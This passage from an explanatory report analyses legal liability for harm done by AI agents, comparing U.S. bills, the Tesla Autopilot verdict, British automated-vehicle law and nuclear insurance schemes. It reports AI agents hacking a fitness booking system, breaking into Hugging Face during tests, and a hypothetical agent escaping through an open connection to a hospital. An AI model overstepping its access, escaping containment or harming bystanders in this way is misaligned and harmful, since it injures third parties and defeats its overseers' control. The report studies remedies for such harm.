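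The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover two groups, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*:

- An operator of an agent would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack.

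Both could face civil claims and criminal charges. The U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against them, including for attempts and conspiracies. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

The difference between the two standards matters when an ordinary person uses an agent. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If the user counts as the operator, he would probably owe nothing, because he had no idea the agent would do this. The agent's developer could be liable if it should have known the agent could break into a booking system and did too little to prevent it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and operator, so a claimant could choose the easier standard.

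It is less clear how much fault the bill would require. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as liability for "reckless design", but "should have known" is the language of negligence. The difference could decide the hospital case, because if nobody at the developer noticed the open internet connection, the developer would probably be liable for negligence but not for recklessness. A company that tests an agent's ability to hack knows that the agent may be able to hack, so the main question would be whether its safeguards were reasonable.

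The lower standard seems sensible for compensation but is harder to defend for prison sentences. Criminal law normally requires more than carelessness, and an engineer who forgot to close a connection is much less blameworthy than one who ignored a warning. Congress could solve this by using negligence for civil claims and recklessness for crimes.

Hawley's slogan, "If you break it, you pay for it," describes strict liability, which neither standard imposes. Under his bill, a developer with reasonable safeguards would not have to pay for damage its agent caused.

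The bill might also fail to compensate families for a death. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" sue, but it defines damage as harm to data or computer systems, and loss mainly as the cost of responding to an attack and restoring service. A dead patient's lost earnings fit neither definition. The act also bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which is close to what the bill would make developers liable for. The bill would have to change these provisions to help the families.

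Other bills since the break-in deal with different problems. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has a similar name, but its full title refers to access and "nondiscriminatory transfer" rather than liability. The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about stopping a model, and would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene if humans lost control of one.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. Wu reported that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, it aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Unlike the Hawley-Murphy bill, which focuses on crime and starts from hacking, the CLAIM Act focuses on compensation and starts from the harm to the victim. A law about harm by agents could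 therefore apply if an agent injured a patient by changing a dose in a system it had permission to use, which no hacking law would cover.

How much the act would help the hospital families depends on what they would still have to prove. Negligence law already lets third parties sue, so confirming that right would add little. The families would have more trouble showing that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the deaths. The act would help them substantially if it presumed carelessness once an agent had broken into a hospital, or if it gave them a right to see the developer's logs before trial.

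### Ohm's proposal and competition with China

Ohm told the senators that existing law offers some ways to hold companies accountable, including negligence, product liability, and federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred new legislation. He urged Congress to consider making developers strictly liable if an agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure.

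This proposal avoids the problem of intent, since a court would not need to decide what the developer or the agent knew. It also avoids two weaknesses of the ARCH Act. It has no threshold of 100 deaths, so three families would have the same rights as 120. And because it covers only serious kinds of harm, a developer would not be strictly liable for a cancelled fitness class. The proposal does not depend on loss of control, so it would also cover an agent that injured a patient while following its instructions exactly.

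Damage to critical infrastructure may be reversible, unlike death and many injuries. Under Ohm's rule, a developer could be strictly liable for a power cut that engineers fixed in an hour. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, so the rule might not have covered the break-in that prompted the hearing. Hospitals are in a sector that the federal government treats as critical, so a hospital might be able to claim for damage to its systems even if no patient died.

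Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful probably won't impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Claimants would then have to show negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model.

The main objection at the hearing was competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage. Another Democrat, Ruben Gallego, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet and social media, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

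Ernst's point is a better argument against a pause than against liability. A developer facing strict liability can keep working as fast as it likes if it compensates the people it injures. Liability raises costs, and expensive precautions could slow some tests, but an American company gains no advantage over a Chinese one when its agents break into an American hospital.

A narrower version of the objection is more convincing. A judgment against a Chinese developer may be worthless if the company has no assets in the United States, whereas an American developer would have to pay. Strict liability could therefore make American models more expensive than Chinese ones without making the Chinese ones safer. One response is to hold operators liable too, as the Hawley-Murphy bill would. An American company would then have a reason to check a Chinese AI agent before using it, although under that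 bill the company would owe nothing for an attack it had not known about.

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. Roll Call reported that AI executives signed a commitment to safety values at the White House on 29 September, including "layers of controls and audits", and that President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". A family could not sue a company for breaking such a promise, but could cite the document in a negligence case as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable.

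### If the agents had entered a hospital

Suppose the agents had entered a California hospital's computers in July instead of Hugging Face's, and three patients had died. This table shows what the families could do under each law or proposal.

| Law or proposal | Could the families sue for the deaths? | Fault they would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (existing law) | Yes | Carelessness |
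| Section 502 (existing law) | Probably not; the hospital could sue for its own losses | Knowing access without permission |
| Unfair Competition Law (existing law) | Only for a court order or the return of money | Knowledge, if they relied on section 502; otherwise an unfair practice |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (existing law) | Probably not; the hospital could sue for its own losses | Intentional access |
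| Hawley-Murphy bill | Only if it widened the act's definitions of damage and loss | Recklessness or carelessness, depending on the wording |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Yes | Depends on the final text |
| Ohm's proposal | Yes, if Congress included a right to sue | None |

LASST's theory would be of little use to the families. A patient might sue under section 502 by claiming to own some of the data in the hospital's records, but the damages would be for harm to the data. The families could also use a breach of section 502 to support a negligence claim, but they would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly, which is harder than proving that it was careless.

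The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act comes closer. A claimant can sue only if the hacking had one of several listed consequences, including physical injury and interference with someone's medical care. Congress clearly expected that hackers might harm patients. But the families would have to show that they suffered "damage or loss" as the act defines those terms, and that somebody intended the access.

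Negligence would therefore be the families' best claim today, and the July timeline would help them prove it. A jury would hear that the developer switched off its usual safeguards, found one of its internal tools compromised, and restarted the tests two days later. The developer would answer that it had taken the tool offline and reasonably believed this had fixed the problem. The developer's reports and METR's findings would give the families far more evidence about the cause than most claimants have at the start of a case.

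The families could also sue even if the hospital did not. Because Hugging Face did not sue, LASST had to argue over whether dozens of hours of staff time amounted to an injury, but nobody would dispute that the families had suffered one.

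## Automated cars: who pays when software is driving

People have died in crashes involving driving software since at least 2016, and the resulting court cases have tested liability rules that no court has yet applied to general-purpose agents. In the United States, victims usually sue the driver and the manufacturer, and a jury divides the blame. Britain has chosen to have the car's insurer pay victims first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

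### The crash in Key Largo

The leading American case is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles an hour on that road, so McGee was pressing the accelerator to travel at 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

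McGee would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). At 62 miles an hour, a car covers that distance in about 11 seconds. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, but the car did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert.

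The crash killed a woman, even though it involved at most a very brief loss of control. McGee could have taken over at any moment by looking up and braking.

### What the victims said was wrong with the car

Angulo and Benavides's estate sued Tesla for strict product liability, using the same tests for a defective design that would apply to an AI model. They had three main criticisms of the design:

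- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but nothing stopped McGee from using it on a two-lane country road. A rival system from Cadillac already refused to work outside its intended conditions.
- Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of it.
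- The car should have warned McGee or braked for the Chevrolet, even though it was parked off the road.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Judge Beth Bloom thought the question was whether it is obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a crash, and she left that to the jury. McGee had testified that he knew the driving was his responsibility but thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Two days before the accident, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make such cars less safe.

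The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Judge Bloom treated them as instructions, not warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it, which would normally defeat a failure-to-warn claim in Florida. However, Tesla supplied the manual electronically, and an expert for the victims said it was hard to reach on the touchscreen, so the jury could decide that Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading it.

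### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed 33% of the total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee had settled with the victims before the trial. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so if his settlement came to less than the other $86 million, the victims cannot collect the difference from Tesla.

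In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then took the case to the regional federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million. As of December 2026, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

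### The human who was supposed to be watching

AI companies often say that a person will supervise an agent, such as by approving each important step. The verdict suggests that such supervision shifts only part of the liability to the supervisor. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he later accepted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. Tesla still had to pay for a third of the harm, because an injury can have more than one proximate cause. People's complacency does not excuse a company whose design foreseeably caused it.

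Tesla (2025) objected in a post-trial motion that no car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that manufacturers will leave such features out if they have to pay for those drivers' accidents.

The objection is strong against the theory about braking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that don't exist, and the car behind may then hit it. The objection is much weaker against the theory about roads, because restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would only have enforced Tesla's own manual, and a competitor had already done something similar.

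Causation was probably the weakest part of the victims' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, thought a later Tesla update would "probably" have prevented the crash by suspending McGee's use of Autopilot that day.

The same reasoning could apply to agents. Someone who receives 50 approval requests a day will soon click "yes" without reading them. The developer's logs may show that most approvals take less than a second, a pattern that would resemble McGee's 23 strikeouts. A developer that knew about this pattern and still relied on human approval as its main safeguard could expect a jury to assign it a substantial share of the blame.

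*Benavides* also resembles the hospital case because the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that earlier Autopilot cases involved no third-party victim. Jurors may blame a driver for trusting the software too much, but they have little reason to blame a woman standing beside a parked car or a patient in a hospital bed. Still, this is one jury's verdict, and an appeals court may reverse it.

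### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, came into force in April 2021. The legal scholar James Goudkamp calls it by far the most significant British development on civil liability for automated vehicles. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless.

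The insurer's liability for death and injury has no upper limit, but its liability for property damage is currently capped at £1.2 million. A victim who was partly to blame receives less. After paying, the insurer can claim against anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. If the owner had tampered with the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay an injured bystander but may be able to recover the money from the owner.

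The act applies only to vehicles on an official list, and a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. Autopilot, which requires constant attention, would not qualify. No car is publicly known to be on the list, so the scheme appears to be untested.

If McGee had crashed in Kent, the victims would therefore have relied on ordinary negligence law. They would probably still have been better protected than in Florida, because British drivers must carry unlimited insurance for injuries to other people, while Florida did not require most drivers to insure against injuring others. McGee's insurer would have paid without anyone having to prove anything about Autopilot.

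However, the sums would have been far smaller than the $59 million the Florida jury awarded Benavides's parents. English law provides a modest fixed award for bereavement, which parents can receive only for a child under 18. Benavides was 22, so her parents could have claimed little beyond funeral costs and any financial support she would have given them.

### The 2024 act and what is in force

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government will authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or drives dangerously.

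The company faces regulatory penalties instead. The government can also order it to compensate road users if it breaches a requirement and they suffer loss or even "annoyance", according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Victims could then receive money without suing anyone.

Only some of this is law so far:

| Part of the 2024 act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wider offence of tampering, covering self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
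| Permits for automated passenger services, such as robotaxis | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on the terms companies can use to market vehicles | In force from 7 January 2027 |
| Authorised vehicles, responsible companies and protection for users-in-charge | Not yet in force; planned for the second half of 2027 |

Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes the marketing rules, which deal with a problem that also arose in *Benavides*. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. The 2024 act tries to remove this ambiguity by making the driver responsible if a car needs watching and the company responsible if it does not.

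### Speed, proof and incentives

Benavides's estate sued in April 2021 and waited more than four years for a verdict. Seven and a half years after the crash, the appeal is still pending. A British victim of a listed vehicle would deal with an insurer that could dispute little except the cause of the accident and the value of the injuries. But the 2018 act sets no deadline for payment, so an insurer could still delay.

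The victims in Florida also needed experts on software design and driver behaviour, and argued with Tesla for years over data from the car. Under the British scheme, the insurer pays the victim first, and it is then the insurer who may have to prove a defect. An insurer can afford experts, and it may notice a pattern across hundreds of claims that no single family could see.

It is harder to say which system gives companies a better reason to improve their software. Suppose a fault in a fleet of 100,000 cars causes £10 million of injuries a year, and the developer could prevent them for £7 million a year. If insurers recover everything they pay out from the developer, it saves £3 million a year by fixing the fault. But if insurers can prove the defect in only half the cases, the developer pays £5 million and has no direct reason to fix it. The cars' owners pay the other £5 million through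 their premiums, at £50 a car each year. Some owners may switch brands, but this would put pressure on the developer only slowly.

An American jury can put much more pressure on a company, but less predictably. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, and that it has settled at least four other Autopilot suits since the verdict. The verdict seems to have changed how Tesla handles lawsuits, but it is less clear whether it has changed the software.

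### Handing back control, stopping and updating

Vehicle rules give a driver seconds to take back control. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to automated lane-keeping systems, a car that can no longer handle a situation must signal the driver to take over and keep driving safely in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights on, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the signal before starting this manoeuvre.

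The British act of 2024 uses the same idea. The person in the driving seat stays protected from prosecution for driving offences for a set period after the car signals them to take over, and the car must be able to handle the situation safely if they never respond.

Ten seconds is enough only if the car can drive safely for that long. McGee's car would have covered about 900 of the 1,000 feet in that time. A developer that relies on handing control back to a person must therefore consider how much damage the system could do while the person works out what is happening.

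Stopping can also be dangerous, and Gruetzemacher gives a similar warning about containing AI agents. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misjudged the type of collision.

Manufacturers can also update a whole fleet within days by sending out new software, but the update may not fix the vehicles' defects. Tesla recalled about two million cars this way in December 2023, after the American regulator found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The regulator later counted 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, and it opened another investigation. Tesla had still not limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

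### What could carry over to AI agents

The easiest rule to transfer is that a company should enforce the limits in its own manual. In the commercial version of the hospital example, suppose the developer's instructions said to run the agent only on isolated machines, but the agent would also run on one connected to the internet. The security company left a connection open, and the agent escaped. Like the victims in *Benavides*, the families could argue that the developer knew where its product was unsafe and let customers use it there anyway.

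If a jury divided the blame as it did in *Benavides*, and each death was worth $5 million, the result under Florida's rules would be:

| | Developer (33%) | Security company (67%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three deaths | $4.95 million | $10.05 million |
| 120 deaths | $198 million | $402 million |

A small security company might be able to pay $10 million with its insurer's help, but it could hardly pay $402 million. The families would lose whatever it could not pay. Dividing liability this way therefore leaves more of the harm uncompensated in a larger disaster, even though neither the verdict nor the British scheme depends on a minimum number of deaths.

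Naming one responsible company in advance could also work for agents, and would spare families an argument over whether the developer or the deployer was to blame. A safe stop is harder to copy. A developer could give an agent access that expires every hour unless a person renews it, so that the agent stops if nobody is supervising it. That would help only while the agent depends on the developer's computers. A car's brakes are part of the car, but the hospital agent was running on outside computers that the developer did not control, so the developer could not have stopped it this way or sent it an update.

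Making the insurer pay first depends even more on the features of cars. A car has a number plate that leads to an insurance policy, but a copy of an agent on a rented server may have nothing connecting it to anyone. Britain already has a partial answer in the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which motor insurers fund to compensate the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund, paid for by AI developers, could compensate the hospital families even if nobody could tell whose agent had caused the deaths.

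Insurers can also set premiums for cars because they have records of millions of similar journeys, and regulators can compare a car with a careful human driver. A general-purpose agent has no such record and no single task to judge it by. Starting with narrower uses would be more practical, such as commercial hacking tests, where an insurer could inspect the setup and refuse to cover a machine with an open internet connection.

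Even a close copy of the 2018 act would not cover the original hospital example. The agent was still in testing, so, like a prototype car that is not on the official list, it would not trigger the insurer's duty to pay. A legislature would have to make insurance compulsory for tests as well as for products on sale. If it did, the insurer would have to pay the three families however long the agent was loose.

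The existing act might cover an escaped agent that took over listed vehicles in London and drove them into pedestrians. Under the act, a car is driving itself if it is in a mode in which no "individual" is controlling it or needs to monitor it, and an AI agent is not an individual. Read literally, the act would make the cars' insurers pay the victims, and the insurers could then claim against the agent's developer. The hospital patients killed by the same agent would have no such protection.

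## Nuclear accidents: capped liability backed by insurance

Nuclear law limits what reactor operators can owe and requires them to arrange the money in advance. A motor insurer can pay for a bad crash out of a year's premiums, but a reactor accident could cost more than the reactor's owner and its insurer have between them. An accident caused by an AI agent might too.

### Companies that cannot pay

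Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Such a company has too little reason to prevent that harm, as Ramakrishnan's example of the $5 billion developer showed.

Suppose a start-up worth $200 million tests hacking agents. Each year the tests have a 1% chance of causing the hospital accident, which would kill 120 people and lead to $600 million in claims, or $5 million per death. The start-up could cut the chance to 0.2% by spending $3 million a year on monitoring. This table shows what it expects to pay each year in damages or premiums, assuming that it is always liable and that insurers charge exactly the expected loss.

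| Arrangement | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Saving | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $2 million | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | No |
| Insured for the full $600 million | $6 million | $1.2 million | $4.8 million | Yes |
| Insured in full, but the insurer cannot tell whether the start-up monitors | $6 million | $6 million | Nothing | No |
| Liability capped at $300 million and insured | $3 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | No |

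The monitoring prevents $4.8 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth buying. An uninsured start-up would not buy it, because most of the benefit goes to people it could never compensate. After an accident, each family would collect about a third of its claim, or less if it had to share with other creditors, as in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Full insurance solves both problems only if the insurer can see what the start-up is doing. Otherwise the start-up has even less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. A cap on liability also weakens the incentive, and in this example any cap below $375 million would make the monitoring a bad purchase for the start-up.

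### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the threat of enormous claims was keeping private companies out of nuclear power. Insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for each reactor, so the government promised another $500 million. Since then, the industry has replaced the government as the main source of money. If an accident happened at a large American reactor today, compensation would come from these layers in turn:

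1. The site's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme then share the cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, even if they had nothing to do with the accident. This adds $15 billion.
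3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those payments adds about $750 million.

The industry's total liability is capped at about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations still set the same amounts for each site and reactor in August 2026.

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, so they do not have to set aside the $15 billion in advance. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The pool would therefore raise about $2.3 billion a year and need more than six years to pay in full, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can ask Congress to advance the money.

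Owners must show every year that they could pay their share. If an owner fails to pay, the Commission can pay on its behalf, claim its property as security and suspend its licence. An AI start-up that owed money to a similar pool could close instead of paying, and in the United States it has no licence that regulators could suspend.

The U.S. Code also limits what insurers can pay out once a federal court finds that claims may exceed the ceiling. They can pay only 15% of the ceiling, about $2.4 billion, unless the court allows more. The plan for distributing the rest must set money aside for illnesses that may not appear for years, such as cancer, so that the first people to sue don't use up all the money.

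For losses above the ceiling, victims depend on Congress. The President must send it a plan for full compensation within 90 days of the court's finding, and the act commits Congress to taking "whatever action is determined to be necessary". The act does not specify where the money would come from, though it allows Congress to tax reactor owners. Families could not enforce this commitment, and a later Congress could decide that very little was necessary.

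### Extraordinary accidents

Victims of a reactor accident normally sue under state law and may have to prove negligence, because the act does not make reactor owners strictly liable for every accident. But after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", owners give up most of their defences. They can no longer argue that they were careful or that the victim was careless. They also cannot object that a claim is late if the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause. They can still dispute whether radiation caused an illness and how much the claim is worth.

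The Commission decides whether an accident was extraordinary. It must find that a substantial amount of radioactive material or radiation escaped from the site, for example enough to give someone outside a whole-body dose above 20 rems, four times the yearly limit for American nuclear workers. It must also find substantial damage outside the site, which means any of the following:

- at least five people died or went to hospital within 30 days, with clinical evidence of injury;
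- one person suffered $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffered $5 million; or
- at least 50 people each suffered $5,000 of damage, and the total reached $1 million.

If a similar test applied to AI, 120 deaths would meet it but three would not. The three deaths would not count towards the dollar amounts either, because those cover only property and the cost of protective measures. But nine days without its computers would probably cost the hospital more than $2.5 million, which would meet the test. The hospital's financial loss, rather than the deaths, would then spare the three families from having to prove negligence.

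The requirement that radioactive material escape resembles a test for loss of control, but it depends on how much escaped, not on how long the operator took to regain control. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The building held in most of the radioactivity, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ruled that the accident was not extraordinary, and the owners kept their legal defences. The Commission admitted to "some reservations" about its test for an extraordinary accident.

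Officials later considered lowering the threshold. Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*, advised the Commission against it, because Congress wanted owners to lose their defences only after an exceptional event. *Abolishing the “Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence” Threshold of the Price-Anderson Act*, a law review article, argues for removing the threshold. Doing so would have helped people near Three Mile Island, who had to leave home and lost wages whether or not much radiation escaped.

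### Making the operator alone liable

Outside the United States, most countries with reactors follow a different model, set out in the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. The operator is strictly liable for any nuclear accident, and nobody else is liable. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims cannot sue the valve's manufacturer. The operator must carry insurance, and the courts of a single country normally hear all the claims.

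American law has a similar effect. Victims can sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool cover whatever the valve maker owes. Even so, in July 2026, Japanese lenders were holding up a $40 billion plan to build reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times story. American officials had promised, but not in writing, that the lenders would not be liable.

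Exclusive liability means victims don't have to argue over who was to blame. It also lets insurers put all their money behind one policy instead of dividing it among dozens of suppliers. But it gives suppliers less reason to be careful. In the commercial version of the hospital example, the developer would pay all the damages even if its customer, the security company, had carelessly left the internet connection open.

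The conventions provide less money than the American scheme. Tran describes three layers under the Paris system: €700 million from the operator, €500 million from the country where the reactor is located, and €300 million from the member countries together. The total of €1.5 billion is roughly a tenth of the American ceiling. The United States belongs to a newer convention that would add about $57 million after an American accident.

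### What the schemes paid and what money could not restore

Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, all of it from the first layer. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Disputed claims took much longer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. According to a draft of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 report to Congress, $29 million of the $71 million went to expenses rather than to victims. Cleaning up the reactor cost another $973 million and took about 12 years.

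The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 was much larger. Under Japanese law the operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), was solely and strictly liable, with no cap, but its compulsory cover was only ¥120 billion, about $1.5 billion at the time. By 2025, damages to the public had passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Commission's draft report gives a figure above $200 billion, which apparently includes the clean-up. Despite its unlimited liability, TEPCO could not pay such sums, so the government financed the compensation through a special fund and took control of the company.

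Liability for an accident like Fukushima's at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, roughly half of what Fukushima's victims had received or claimed by then. Congress would have to decide what to do about damages above the cap.

Japan's government declared the reactors stable in December 2011, nine months after the accident, but about 300 square kilometres of land near the plant remained closed to residents in 2025. TEPCO paid people for their homes but could not bring back the neighbours and jobs their towns had lost.

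Some of the deaths also closely resembled those in the hospital example. Elderly patients died during or after a chaotic evacuation of a hospital and a care home near the plant. Court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three former TEPCO executives for negligently causing 44 deaths, but the courts acquitted them. The families could still seek compensation from TEPCO because it was strictly liable.

### Trout's proposal for AI

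Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences". These are events that cause catastrophic losses or "easily could have". Lawmakers could define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Developers would have to carry insurance against them.

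The families in the basic hospital example could rely on the words "easily could have" to argue that an agent that disrupted a hospital for nine days might easily have killed hundreds, even though it killed three. The ARCH Act, by contrast, generally counts actual deaths. Trout's proposal also doesn't depend on whether the developer had sold the agent, so it could cover a laboratory test.

Trout argues that a cap set well above a company's wealth and backed by insurance would get victims more than unlimited liability would, because a company's wealth limits what it can pay. Without a cap, in his view, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be too high for anyone to pay. He also thinks that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful.

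He justifies exclusive liability partly by arguing that developers can prevent accidents more cheaply than their customers can, especially as models become more autonomous. As with the ARCH Act's exemption for deployers, this argument is less persuasive when a customer deliberately switches off the safeguards. The nuclear conventions let an operator recover what it paid from someone who caused an accident on purpose or who had agreed by contract to pay, and an AI law could copy that rule.

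### When insurers reduce risk

Insurance spreads losses, but it does not necessarily prevent them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

His answer depends partly on how badly companies would behave without insurance. If a product hurts its own buyers, customers leave and the company has a reason to fix it. That incentive is missing when accidents hurt strangers, and executives find rare disasters easy to ignore. Insurers can therefore do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and the victims would not be customers, as with the hospital patients. Trout adds that the developers who most underestimate a danger may be the ones who move fastest, and insurance makes them pay a premium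 each year based on a more sober estimate.

It also depends on whether insurers can and will act. They can inspect, set conditions, charge risky companies more and pay for safety research. But critics have found insurers that cut prices to win customers, accepted token compliance or helped companies hide information. An insurer may hesitate to pay for research that its rivals can use for free.

Trout thinks nuclear insurers avoid these problems because a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the liability policies. It has no rival to undercut it, and its engineers inspect the plants. Reactor owners also insure one another against damage to their own plants, through a company whose members must join a safety institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and to the Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs.

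For AI, he recommends requiring a few major developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. An insurer owned by a single developer would not qualify, since that developer would in effect be insuring itself. He rejects a broad duty to insure against every kind of AI risk.

The nuclear evidence is encouraging, but the Commission also inspected the plants and could shut them down, so nobody knows how well the insurers would have done alone. Trout himself says that insurance cannot replace regulation.

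### What insurers cover and exclude

Ordinary insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no plans to exclude them.

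Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, mostly for everyday failures. Tran notes that major insurers are testing policies for financial losses from chatbots that make things up, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering similar policies in 2025. Cover for a catastrophe is much scarcer. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one source thought the figure was lower. Even $300 million would cover half of the $600 million in claims from 120 deaths.

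Every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents too, but the law requires reactor owners to buy specialised cover. No such law applies to AI developers. If the security company's policy excludes AI, and the developer has too little cover of its own, there may be no insurance to pay the hospital families.

### The case against copying the nuclear scheme

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability cap a subsidy. They argue that nuclear power looks cheaper than it is because reactor owners keep the profits while victims or taxpayers bear any loss above $16.3 billion. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money and are paid sooner than they would be through ordinary lawsuits.

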